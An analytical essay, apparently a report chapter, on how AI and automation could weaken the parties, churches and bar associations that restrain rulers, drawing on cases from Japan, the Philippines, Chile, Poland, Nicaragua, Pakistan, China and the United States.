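In their fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. After a typed conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

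It is much easier to give away pennies from an unexpected bonus than to pay a party every month. Still, parties ask for small donations mostly by email and text message, and AI can write and answer those messages at very little cost. This helps a party less if it depends on a few very large donors.

Message testing may need even fewer people. Campaigns have long sent different versions of an email to small samples and kept the one that raised the most money. AI can write hundreds of versions and predict how different voters will react, although a campaign still has to check the predictions against real people. Canvassers used to provide some of this information about voters by reporting what they heard on doorsteps. A leader could ignore an unwelcome report from an AI system more easily than one from canvassers, who might quit.

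AI can also draft policies and sort through suggestions from the public. Before Japan's election in February 2026, a new party called Team Mirai collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions through an AI app, according to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). The party still had to choose among the suggestions. It decided to keep the national sales tax unchanged, while the major parties promised to cut it. Activists outside parties can use similar tools, for example to draft ballot initiatives.

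AI can do the clerical part of candidate selection, such as searching applicants' finances, voting records and old social media posts, and can estimate who would do best in a district. It cannot settle who has the right to choose. Orbán took over nominations by rewriting his party's rules. A leader's office could do the same without changing the rules, by telling the system to favor loyal applicants and then presenting the ranking as neutral.

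### Would leaders listen less?

If AI takes over much of this work, party leaders may no longer need to listen to their volunteers and staff. The deterrence condition can apply here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader expects to gain 2 percentage points of the vote by breaking a promise but would lose 3 points if angry volunteers stayed home, so the leader keeps the promise. If AI could do half the volunteers' work, the leader would lose only 1.5 points if they stayed home, and would gain overall by breaking the promise.

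The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. The persuasion experiments did not examine what happens inside parties, and Frantz and colleagues did not measure how much leaders depended on volunteers. They did find that when democratic governments monitored, censored or blocked the internet more, their leaders tended to become more personalist the following year. They found no evidence of the reverse. This suggests that digital technology can strengthen leaders against their parties, but censoring critics is very different from automating a campaign.

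Volunteers do not always restrain leaders. Some join because they admire the leader, and they may help punish legislators who dissent. Van Haute notes that right-wing populist parties in Europe have been gaining members while the old mass parties have been losing them. If AI replaced volunteers who admire the leader, a party's moderates might even benefit, because the leader would have fewer people to mobilize against them. A large membership is most likely to restrain a leader when members can choose candidates and have ties to the party that predate the leader.

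AI also cannot cast a legislator's vote. Its effect on legislators would depend on who controls the campaign software and voter data. If the party leader's office controls them, a legislator who rebels could lose the means to run a modern campaign. But if legislators can buy equally good AI themselves, losing the party's help would matter less, and some may find it easier to rebel.

### A party with 2,600 members

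Cheap AI could also give voters more parties to choose from. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded Team Mirai in May 2025 and won a seat in Japan's upper house that July. In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the more powerful lower house, with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9% of the total, according to Asia Times. It had about 2,600 members that month, according to the Wikipedia article *Team Mirai*. That is roughly 1,500 votes per member, compared with about 30 for Labour when it won Britain's 2024 election.

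AI was central to the campaign. Sanders and Schneier, who admire the party, say that people have spent about 8,000 hours talking to its AI interviewer, which asks voters about an issue, answers their questions and challenges their views. The party still used volunteers, and built an app that turned their work into a game. Before the election, the app recorded about 100,000 actions a day.

It is hard to know how much AI contributed to the result. Proportional representation helps small parties win seats, and Anno was already well known after coming fifth in the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo. His single upper-house seat also brought the party about $1 million in public money, which helped pay for engineers. Its annual public funding has since risen to about $5 million. A new party in a country without such subsidies, or with elections that favor large parties, would have a harder time.

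Established parties can use the same technology. Team Mirai publishes its software for anyone to use, and Anno said the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which won the February election overwhelmingly, had agreed to adopt two of the tools. If every party has similar AI, a newcomer may catch up on research and advertising but still lack local politicians. In July 2026 Team Mirai said it would limit the number of candidates it ran in the spring 2027 local elections and focus on building a record in parliament, according to Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026).

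Team Mirai would show one of Frantz's main warning signs, because its leader, Anno, founded it. But it also has a detailed policy program and invites the public to help shape it, which parties devoted to one person seldom do. It is still unclear whether the party could restrain Anno in a dispute, because most of its lawmakers are new to parliament and have had little time to build support of their own.

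Parties that campaign with AI may also come to depend on the companies that supply it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every party had equal access. A supplier could also cut off an entire campaign in the week before an election, whereas volunteers decide one by one whether to abandon a party. Using several suppliers would reduce this risk, as would running an open model on the party's own computers.

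### AI as party leader or candidate

A few campaigns have gone further and presented AI as a politician. In Denmark in 2022, an artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars. The party did not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. In Britain's 2024 election, the businessman Steve Endacott ran as "AI Steve", promising to let a chatbot gather voters' views and help decide how he would vote. He received 179 votes.

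In September 2025 a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced that AI would replace its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, who had stepped down after the party's candidates failed to win any seats. The party said the AI would help decide matters such as how to divide resources among members, but would not dictate their political activities. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, became the AI's assistant.

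These experiments have won almost no support, and people remained legally responsible in all of them. But they raise the practical question of who can change the AI's instructions when a party hands decisions to it. If the members can, they could overrule the AI much as they would a human leader. If only the founder can, the party is still personalist, and its members may find it harder to see who made a decision they dislike.

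## Religious institutions as independent centers of power

A ruler can often control a party through its nominations or a union through its dues. Religious bodies are usually harder to control because their members believe that religious authority comes from God or a sacred tradition, so a government can't grant it or take it away. Many are also older than the states that govern them. Some religious bodies have used this independence to oppose dictators, but others have endorsed them.

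### What makes a religious body independent

A religious institution's independence depends partly on who funds it. In Iran before the 1979 revolution, Shia clergy collected religious dues directly from believers, so the Shah could not silence them by stopping their pay. Argentina's bishops were in a weaker position because the state paid them a salary, which the military junta set in 1979 at 80% of a judge's.

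Religious bodies also have buildings where people gather every week, so nobody has to call a meeting. A government that bans political gatherings will usually hesitate to ban worship. Weekly worship therefore eases both the coordination problem and the collective action problem.

The messages a congregation hears depend on who appoints the clergy. In Turkey, a state directorate, the Diyanet, employs the imams and distributes Friday sermons. During the attempted coup of July 2016, mosques across the country called people into the streets to defend the elected government, which helped defeat the coup. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's opponents would have had little chance of using the same loudspeakers against him.

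Poland's communist government could only veto the Church's choice of bishops, and it used the veto badly. It rejected several candidates for archbishop of Kraków before accepting Karol Wojtyła, who officials thought had no interest in politics. Wojtyła became archbishop in 1964 and Pope John Paul II in 1978.

A foreign headquarters gives a church a leader whom the local police cannot arrest. It can also hold a community together across borders. When Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland between them, the Catholic Church was the only institution that linked Poles under all three empires, according to Grzymala-Busse and Slater's *Making Godly Nations*. But a headquarters also has its own interests. The Vatican negotiated defensive treaties with Mussolini's Italy and Nazi Germany, according to Millennial's *World War II, Vatican II, and Catholic Support for Democracy* (2018). The German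 treaty barred priests from party politics.

### How bishops made repression expensive

In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election on 7 February 1986. A week later the country's Catholic bishops declared that a government that kept power through fraud had no moral basis. On 22 February the defense minister and a senior general mutinied with a few hundred soldiers. Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, went on the Church's station, Radio Veritas, and asked people to protect the mutineers.

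Hundreds of thousands of people filled the avenue outside the rebels' camps. Nuns knelt and prayed in front of armored vehicles, and the crews, most of them Catholic, refused to drive through the crowd. Marcos left the country on 25 February.

Chile's Church could not bring down General Augusto Pinochet, but it protected some of his victims and recorded what happened to the rest. A month after his September 1973 coup, leaders of several faiths formed a committee to help people the government was persecuting. Pinochet forced them to close it in late 1975. Cardinal Raúl Silva Henríquez, the archbishop of Santiago, then opened the Vicariate of Solidarity on 1 January 1976. It was legally part of the archdiocese, so Pinochet could not close it without attacking the Church.

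The Vicariate's lawyers filed thousands of habeas corpus petitions, and judges rejected nearly all of them. But the petitions recorded names, dates and witnesses' accounts. After Pinochet left the presidency in 1990, a truth commission and then prosecutors used the Vicariate's archive. The Church could not always protect its own staff, and in March 1985 police officers abducted and murdered José Manuel Parada, who worked for the Vicariate.

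Poland's Church was slower to defend people outside it. Grzymala-Busse and Slater write that it mainly protected itself during the 1950s and 1960s and spoke out more forcefully for human rights from the 1970s. After the government declared martial law in December 1981, parishes handed out aid to prisoners' families and gave supporters of the banned Solidarity union places to meet. Secret police officers murdered one of the boldest priests, Jerzy Popiełuszko, in 1984. The head of the Polish Church, Józef Glemp, was more cautious and had urged Poles on the first day of martial law not to fight. His caution frustrated many in Solidarity but helped the bishops act as go-betweens when the government agreed to talks in 1989.

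### Why some resist and others obey

These cases are famous because the bishops sided with the opposition. In *Explaining the Political Ambivalence of Religion*, Philpott (2007) compared religious bodies across faiths and regions to explain why some support democracy while others support autocrats or violence. Philpott emphasized two influences. One is differentiation, or how independent the religious body and the state are of each other in their basic authority. The other is political theology, the body's ideas about justice and legitimate government.

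The Catholic Church's change of position on religious liberty shows why ideas matter. Until the 1960s, the Church taught that countries with a Catholic majority should make Catholicism the state religion and restrict other faiths. Before 1945, Church officials endorsed authoritarian governments in Portugal, Spain, Austria and Vichy France. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide meeting of bishops, declared religious liberty a basic right of every person. *The Catholic Church, Human Rights, and Democracy* (Carozza and Philpott, 2012) calls this the council's most important break with the Church's medieval model of political authority.

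Although the new teaching applied everywhere, according to Philpott it encouraged democratization in Brazil, Poland and the Philippines but not in Argentina, Hungary or Rwanda. Philpott's earlier article, *Christianity and Democracy* (2004), found that the Church was most likely to have a strong influence where its governance, foreign links and domestic alliances were separate from the state. But independence alone is not enough for democratization. Iran's clergy had their own money, mosques and followers, and after helping to overthrow one autocrat they built another authoritarian state.

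It is hard to tell whether churches resist because they are independent or become independent by resisting. A church that criticizes a dictator may lose its subsidies and its seat at official ceremonies, and will then look independent because it resisted. The Vicariate, for example, became a separate center of power partly because Pinochet had closed its predecessor.

The political scientist Anthony Gill offered a less flattering explanation in *Rendering unto Caesar* (1997). Bishops in Latin America took up the cause of the poor and opposed dictators to keep their parishioners where Protestants and other rivals were winning over poor Catholics. Bishops who faced little competition stayed on good terms with military rulers. The book contrasts Chile with Argentina and draws on evidence from 12 countries.

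Twelve countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and a concern for attendance doesn't easily explain why some bishops risked their lives. Poland also fits the theory badly, since its Church had almost no religious competitors and resisted anyway, although one could answer that it was competing with the Communist Party. Competition also didn't always make bishops more tolerant. Gill notes in *Religious Liberty Benefits All Faiths in Latin America*, an article for the Berkley Center, that Catholic leaders first responded to Protestant growth by trying to restrict Protestants' right to organize.

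Grzymala-Busse and Slater explain how the Polish and Philippine churches gained moral authority despite long records of collaboration. The Polish Church gained it by confronting a hostile state on the nation's behalf, while the Philippine Church gained it mostly by doing what a weak state did not, such as running schools, caring for the sick and settling disputes. In the early 1990s, more than 80% of Poles and 90% of Filipinos expressed considerable confidence in the Church.

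Churches can use this authority for their own priorities. Grzymala-Busse's working paper *Weapons of the Meek* describes churches that rally voters for a party in return for the policies they want. Her book *Nations under God* (2015) argues that the most trusted churches can do better by influencing ministries and legislation directly. *Latin American Catholicism in an Age of Religious and Political Pluralism* adds that several churches that had opposed dictators later turned to defending their institutional interests. Large majorities in both Poland and the Philippines disapprove of Church involvement in politics, so a church that intervenes often may lose the trust that makes its interventions effective.

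Robert Woodberry argued more broadly in *The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy* (2012) that Protestant missionaries helped democracy develop. They wanted converts to read the Bible, so they spread schools and printing presses, and their methods of organizing encouraged people to form other associations. Woodberry found that their historical presence accounted for about half the variation in democracy across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Elena Nikolova and Jakub Polansky replied in *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy* (2021) that the result disappeared when they used other measures of democracy and longer periods. Missionaries also tended to settle in healthier, more accessible places, which might have developed faster without them. Even if Woodberry is right, the process took generations, so it tells us little about whether religious leaders can restrain a ruler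 in the short term.

### A protected church and a persecuted one

The Russian Orthodox Church was powerful, but it was also useful to President Vladimir Putin. Linos notes that for many years it never had to assert its rights. A government has no reason to attack a church that supports it, so the absence of conflict does not show whether power or usefulness protected the Church.

Other believers did not have this protection. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, supported Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 a Church court defrocked Ioann Koval, a Moscow priest who had replaced "victory" with "peace" in a prayer that Kirill had ordered clergy to read. A church can use its control over its clergy to keep a ruler out of its affairs, but also to silence dissenting priests on the ruler's behalf.

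Nicaragua's government has attacked almost everything a church depends on. During mass protests against President Daniel Ortega in 2018, Catholic bishops mediated talks and priests sheltered wounded demonstrators. Ortega's government later expelled the Vatican's ambassador, froze diocesan bank accounts, seized the Jesuits' university and banned most religious processions. In 2024 it ended the tax exemption for offerings. A 2025 constitutional revision required religious organizations to stay free of foreign control, which is difficult for the Catholic Church because the pope appoints its bishops.

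Nicaraguan police detained Bishop Rolando Álvarez in August 2022. He refused to board a plane that carried 222 other prisoners into exile in February 2023, and the next day a court sentenced him to more than 26 years in prison. The government sent him to Rome in January 2024 after talks with the Vatican. The Church's headquarters abroad helped secure his release, though not his return to his diocese.

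Nicaragua's bishops had congregations, buildings and international sympathy, much like their counterparts in Manila. The main difference was that Ortega's police and armed supporters had already crushed the 2018 protests without a serious split, so he could expect the Church's condemnation to do him little harm, at least in the short run.

### What automation would change

A church's leverage depends far less on its members' jobs than a union's does. If machines did all the work, a priest could still call an order sinful, and people without jobs might have more time for worship. Religious bodies are therefore among the organized groups most likely to survive automation with their members and routines intact.

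But condemnation hurts a ruler mainly through the people who act on it. The armored vehicles in Manila might have driven on if they had had no crews. Suppose, using invented numbers, that condemnation would do a ruler 20 units of harm, with 12 coming from soldiers and officials who stopped cooperating and 8 from lost votes and foreign aid. A ruler who expected to gain 10 units by arresting a bishop would leave the bishop alone. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials, the harm would fall to 8 units, and the ruler would benefit from the arrest.

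AI could also weaken churches that built their authority by providing services. If a government can offer every child a good AI tutor and every village a good AI doctor, fewer families will need the parish school or the mission clinic. Churches may lose less authority than this suggests, since religious organizations can win mass loyalty through sustained contact alone, even if they provide few services, as Grzymala-Busse and Slater note. Continued attendance is therefore especially important.

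### When the government watches the congregation

Surveillance can record who attends a religious gathering each week. Communist governments relied on informers among the clergy, who could report only what they heard, whereas cameras and speech recognition can cover every service.

China has gone furthest in this direction. Authorities in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs are Muslim, have installed cameras and face scanners at mosques. Human Rights Watch examined a police app used there and found that officers had to investigate people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", which puts a mosque's donors at risk as well as its preachers.

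The experience of Beijing's Zion Church shows that a congregation can refuse surveillance but may be punished for it. In 2018 this large unregistered Protestant church rejected an official demand to install cameras, and the government closed its building. Zion moved much of its worship online and into small groups, and it spread to many other cities. In October 2025 police detained its founder, Jin Mingri, and other pastors and staff in several cities. The month before, China had published rules that allow clergy to preach online only through platforms run by licensed religious organizations. Online worship helped the church survive the loss of its building, but it also moved services onto networks that the government could monitor and regulate.

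AI could also make government control of clerical appointments more effective. Polish officials misjudged Karol Wojtyła, the future John Paul II, because they had limited information and read it poorly. A government that can veto appointments could now have software compare decades of a candidate's sermons, messages and contacts with those of clergy who later caused trouble. The software would make mistakes, since few bishops have changed history and it would have little data to learn from. But a cautious government could reject anyone who had ever shown independence, without having to predict which candidate would be the next John Paul II.

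The Vatican has given China's government a role in choosing bishops under an agreement first signed in 2018 and renewed in 2024 for four years. The text is still secret. The Vatican says that the pope has the final decision, but Chinese authorities have sometimes installed or moved bishops without waiting for his approval. The Vatican accepted the arrangement to keep Chinese Catholics in one church, but it means that a candidate must be acceptable to the government he might need to oppose as a bishop.

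### Smaller congregations and AI pastors

Many churches were losing people before AI could replace anything they did. Polish parishes, which count worshippers on one Sunday each autumn, counted 57% of the Catholics expected at Mass in 1982, during martial law, and less than 30% in recent years. A Polish primate who called people into the streets today would reach a much smaller audience than Glemp did. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Christians' share of the world's population had fallen from 30.6% to 28.8% between 2010 and 2020, while Muslims' share had grown.

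Automation may be adding to the decline. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, used data on more than 3 million people and found that religiosity fell more where people had greater exposure to robots and AI. The pattern appeared across countries, American metropolitan areas and individuals. The researchers controlled for wealth and some other technologies, but places that automate early differ from others in many ways, so the data can't prove the causal claim in the title.

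People already use AI for some of what they once took to clergy. Bible Chat, an app that answers religious questions, had more than 30 million downloads by 2025. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus in its confessional booth for two months. Visitors had about 900 conversations with it, and two-thirds of those who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. These visitors were probably more curious about the idea than most Catholics, and many may never have tried it again.

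AI does less well as a preacher. Jackson and colleagues ran another set of studies, *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), which included a randomized experiment at a Taoist temple. People found a robot less credible than a human preacher, and those who heard the robot were less committed to their religion afterwards. This may protect clergy for a while, although the robots recited prepared sermons and could not hold personal conversations as chatbots now can.

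Where believers get advice matters more for political power than how good the advice is. A believer who asks an app about guilt or grief may receive excellent comfort, but won't meet the neighbors who might later stand together in front of a tank. A government can also put pressure on whoever distributes the app. In 2021 Apple removed a popular Quran app from its Chinese store at officials' request. Religious bodies could reduce these risks by running their own systems and using them to handle paperwork, so that priests have more time to visit people.

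### The pope's encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on labor from which modern Catholic social teaching developed. Leo XIII defended workers' right to form associations, so the date ties AI to an older argument about how people without capital can protect themselves.

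Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is partly about who controls AI. Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, reads it as a challenge to the "impressive dominance" of those who control the technologies that everyone else increasingly depends on. Fortunato thinks Leo poses the question of control more clearly than most policy debates do, but notes that the encyclical contains no regulatory blueprint and does not answer the question in economic or political terms. Paul VI raised a related concern in 1971, when he called for new forms of democracy "to counterbalance increasing technocracy", as Carozza and Philpott recount.

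The day after signing the encyclical, Leo set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to a commentary of the same title, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The commission can coordinate the Vatican's work, but it has no authority over governments or AI companies.

Other religious bodies have also mostly issued statements. In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions followed at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI in 2023. A company that signs such principles and later ignores them risks some embarrassment, but none of these texts includes a penalty.

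A statement can still prepare people to act. In their 1986 declaration, the Philippine bishops told Catholics which side had cheated, before Sin asked people to go to the camps. *Magnifica Humanitas* could prepare Catholics in a similar way if bishops later asked them to oppose a particular use of AI, such as face recognition at places of worship. The demand would need to be specific enough for people to tell whether a government or company had met it.

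Churches could also use their money to influence AI companies. Catholic organizations run thousands of hospitals and schools, which buy a lot of software and could refuse to buy it from companies that help governments spy on believers. A few religious investors have already tried to influence these companies as shareholders. In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, an order of nuns in New York, asked Amazon's shareholders to stop the company from selling face recognition to governments unless its board found that the technology did not harm civil rights. The proposal received 2.4% of the vote.

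## Bar associations and lawyers who act together

Bar associations are the professional bodies of lawyers, and in many countries they also license and discipline their members. They can call a government's act unlawful, much as a bishop can call it a sin. They usually have elected leaders, regular dues and a branch near every large courthouse, so they have much of what makes a union or a church hard to suppress.

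Lawyers' most obvious leverage is their labor. Most courts can't get through a normal day's cases without them, so a boycott quickly creates a backlog. Professional discipline also gives the profession some influence over government lawyers, who need a license too. In 2024 a New York court disbarred Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's former lawyer, for false statements about the 2020 election.

Lawyers also defend people whom the government wants to isolate. A bar association can ease the coordination problem by declaring an act illegal. The American Bar Association (ABA) did this with Trump's orders against law firms, saying they claimed "power that the president does not have", according to the ABA Journal.

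### What lawyers will fight for

Terence Halliday, Lucien Karpik and Malcolm Feeley compared lawyers' politics across several continents in *Fighting for Political Freedom* (2007). They concluded that lawyers often mobilize for basic civil freedoms, such as access to a lawyer, protection from arbitrary arrest, free speech and independent courts, but seldom mobilize as a profession for wider causes such as land reform or higher wages. Lawyers are also more likely to succeed when judges, prosecutors and legal scholars join them.

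One reason is that lawyers disagree about most other things. A bar association's members include people who represent landlords and people who represent tenants, so a campaign on rent would split it. Both groups need judges who decide cases on the law. Lawyers' income and status also depend on such judges, so they have both self-interested and principled reasons to defend them.

There are exceptions in both directions. In India in the 1980s, lawyers and judges used public interest lawsuits to help bonded laborers and slum dwellers. In Germany in 1933, the main lawyers' association did little to resist as the Nazis drove Jewish lawyers out of the profession, and many of its members gained clients as a result. After Singapore's Law Society criticized a bill on the foreign press in 1986, Parliament barred it from commenting on legislation unless the government asked.

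Scholars study dramatic movements more than the many occasions when lawyers did nothing, so the comparison may overstate how often lawyers mobilize. It is more convincing about which causes unite them when they do mobilize.

### Pakistan's lawyers' movement

On 9 March 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president and army chief, summoned Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry and asked him to resign. Chaudhry's court had been asking what happened to people who disappeared after the intelligence agencies apparently detained them. It was also likely to hear challenges to Musharraf's plan to stay in power. Chaudhry refused, and Musharraf suspended him.

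Pakistan had roughly 80,000 lawyers. They boycotted the courts, sometimes for whole days and sometimes for a few hours a week, and marched in their black suits. Chaudhry traveled the country speaking to bar associations. In May his drive from Islamabad to Lahore, which normally took four or five hours, took about 25 because crowds filled the road. A week later, more than 40 people died in violence in Karachi when he tried to speak there. On 20 July the Supreme Court reinstated him.

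Musharraf declared a state of emergency on 3 November, suspended the constitution and demanded that judges swear a new oath. About 60 senior judges refused or never got the chance. Police arrested thousands of lawyers and confined Chaudhry to his house. Many lawyers then refused to appear before the judges who had taken the oath, and bar associations punished members who broke the boycott. The punishments eased the collective action problem, because a lawyer could no longer count on collecting fees while colleagues gave up theirs.

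Opposition parties won the election of February 2008. Lawyers marched on Islamabad that June but achieved nothing. Musharraf resigned in August to avoid impeachment, but the new president, Asif Ali Zardari, broke his promises to restore Chaudhry. A second march began on 12 March 2009. Three days later the opposition leader Nawaz Sharif defied house arrest in Lahore, and the police let his convoy leave the city. The army chief pressed the government to settle, and the prime minister announced Chaudhry's reinstatement early on 16 March, before the marchers reached the capital.

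The boycotts alone probably would not have been enough. They hurt litigants, who waited longer, and lawyers, who lost fees, more than they hurt Musharraf. The lawyers won once a large party joined them and the police would not stop the march. But it was the lawyers who kept the dispute going for two years, through an emergency, an assassination and a change of government, when an unorganized crowd would have given up.

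The lawyers' unity did not extend far beyond the courts. In January 2011 some lawyers threw rose petals at the man who had murdered the governor of Punjab for criticizing the blasphemy law. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment moved the Supreme Court's main constitutional powers to a new court. Two Supreme Court judges resigned, but lawyers did not mount anything like the movement of 2007.

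### China's arrests of rights lawyers

China had few rights lawyers, and no independent bar association backed them. In 2015, perhaps several hundred of the country's about 300,000 lawyers took politically sensitive cases. The All China Lawyers Association answers to the Ministry of Justice. Officials review the standing of lawyers and firms each year, so a rights lawyer could lose a license without a trial.

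These lawyers had begun to act together anyway. They signed open letters, traveled to one another's trials and used messaging groups to publicize detentions. On 9 July 2015 the lawyer Wang Yu disappeared from her home in Beijing, and over the following weeks police detained or questioned more than 300 lawyers, legal staff and activists. Zhou Shifeng, the head of Wang Yu's firm, received seven years in prison for subversion. Wang Quanzhang, another lawyer at the firm, was out of contact with his family for more than three years before a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

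In 2016, new rules in China threatened firms with penalties if their lawyers used open letters or online campaigns to pressure the authorities. The rules targeted coordination, since a lawyer could still defend a client but not rally colleagues. Most Chinese lawyers handled contracts, divorces and ordinary crimes, and had little reason to risk their careers. In Pakistan, Musharraf also arrested thousands of lawyers, but their associations could elect replacements for jailed leaders and punish members who broke ranks. The equivalent association in China sided with the government.

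### The orders against American law firms

American law firms are much richer than either group, but in 2025 their wealth proved a weakness. In March and April, President Trump signed executive orders against five large firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The firms had represented his opponents or causes he disliked. Perkins Coie, for example, had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.

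The orders suspended security clearances and restricted the firms' access to federal buildings. The most damaging provision required federal contractors to disclose any business with a targeted firm, which gave companies a reason to find other lawyers. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that the order "could easily have destroyed our firm". Michaels (2026) recounts in *WILL THE BIG COWERING LAW FIRMS NOW STAND UP TO TRUMP* that clients had said they could not stay, and that Karp thought even a court victory might not bring them back. Karp also complained that rival firms had tried to take Paul Weiss's clients and lawyers instead of supporting it.

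Paul Weiss settled, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight more firms then made deals before Trump issued any order against them: Skadden, Milbank, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher and Cadwalader. Together the nine promised $940 million in free legal work for causes the administration favored.

This is close to Weingast's game, in which a sovereign attacks one group while the others do nothing. If the largest firms had all refused to settle, contractors could hardly have avoided every one of them. But each firm could lose clients to a competitor that settled first. In April 2025, more than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the 20 largest by revenue did.

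The other four targeted firms sued, and all won in the district courts. In the first ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) noted that the deals had only postponed the threat to the firms that settled. The judge later confirmed that the injunction protected only Perkins Coie, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Every other firm therefore still had to sue or negotiate on its own.

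The Justice Department appealed. On 2 March 2026 it asked to drop the Perkins Coie appeal, then reversed itself the next day without explanation. Numerous bar associations, 239 former judges and 21 states backed the firms, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. At the hearing on 14 May, a government lawyer argued that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if the reason was a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* said the clearances may be the government's best chance of a partial win. The appeals court seemed likely to rule within weeks, but the cases were still pending in early November, according to Michaels.

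The ABA has sued over the whole campaign against law firms, a suit that would help firms that cannot or will not sue alone. Judge Amir Ali let the case proceed on 31 March 2026, finding that the ABA had plausibly alleged a realistic threat of sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA's Trump 'Law Firm Intimidation' Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026). On 16 November, Ali ordered the White House to hand over drafts, memos and emails about the orders or claim privilege over those documents, according to Raw Story's *Karoline Leavitt smear lands Trump in hot water* (2026).

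After the nine firms settled, the Justice Department subpoenaed them, and some fear new orders if they resist, according to Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026). Some of the firms have provided less under the deals than the headline amounts. Kirkland & Ellis promised $125 million of free work, and its lawyer said in November that it had provided nearly $12 million, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million*.

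The greater harm may come from big firms no longer accepting certain cases. Small firms, which have less to fear from retaliation, now handle an outsize share of the cases against the administration, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*. Eighteen scholars told the appeals court that the orders resembled attacks on lawyers in autocracies and weakening democracies, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The method is similar, but the American firms could go to independent judges, and none of their lawyers went to prison for suing.

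### How AI could help small firms and people without lawyers

Big firms matter in big cases partly because they have enough people to do the work. If the government hands over a million documents and a lawyer can review 50 an hour, reading them all takes 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. A firm of five lawyers would have to turn the case down or find another firm to share it. With AI to sort the documents and draft routine motions, the small firm might handle the case alone. If so, a president would have to intimidate many more firms to leave an opponent without counsel.

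Early tests support part of this. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six legal tasks with and without AI. With OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, productivity rose 34% to 140% on most tasks, although the model invented some material. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products scored 74% to 78% on American legal research questions, compared with 69% for lawyers. Today's models are considerably better. But courts have caught hundreds of lawyers and litigants citing cases that AI made up, and a small firm suing the government needs to keep the judge's trust.

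People without a lawyer could gain even more. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. Similar tools could help families draft petitions for detained relatives.

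A chatbot could not visit the relative in jail, though, or notice the bruises. Conversations with it may not be confidential, either. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude did not have the protection that conversations with a lawyer have. If a dissident prepares a defense with a chatbot, prosecutors may be able to use the conversations as evidence.

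### A smaller and poorer profession

The same tools could leave fewer lawyers to join a boycott, depending on demand for legal services. Suppose AI lets each lawyer handle twice as many cases. The country would then need half as many lawyers if the number of cases stayed the same, three-quarters as many if cheaper services brought in 50% more cases, and as many as before if cases doubled. The large unmet need for legal help makes some growth likely, but many of the people who need that help may use AI without hiring a lawyer.

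About 93% of American law graduates in the class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest rate the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. This rate lags behind firms' hiring decisions, because large firms choose many recruits about two years before they start. AI may affect support staff first. In November 2025 the London firm Clifford Chance planned to cut about a tenth of its business services jobs in London, partly because of AI.

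If the legal profession shrank, bar associations would collect less in dues and have fewer young members, who have often driven protests. The profession's politics might change too. If a few large firms used AI to take over most of the paid work, the profession would depend more on the kind of firm that settled in 2025. If small firms used AI to compete with large ones, the profession could become harder to intimidate, even with fewer members.

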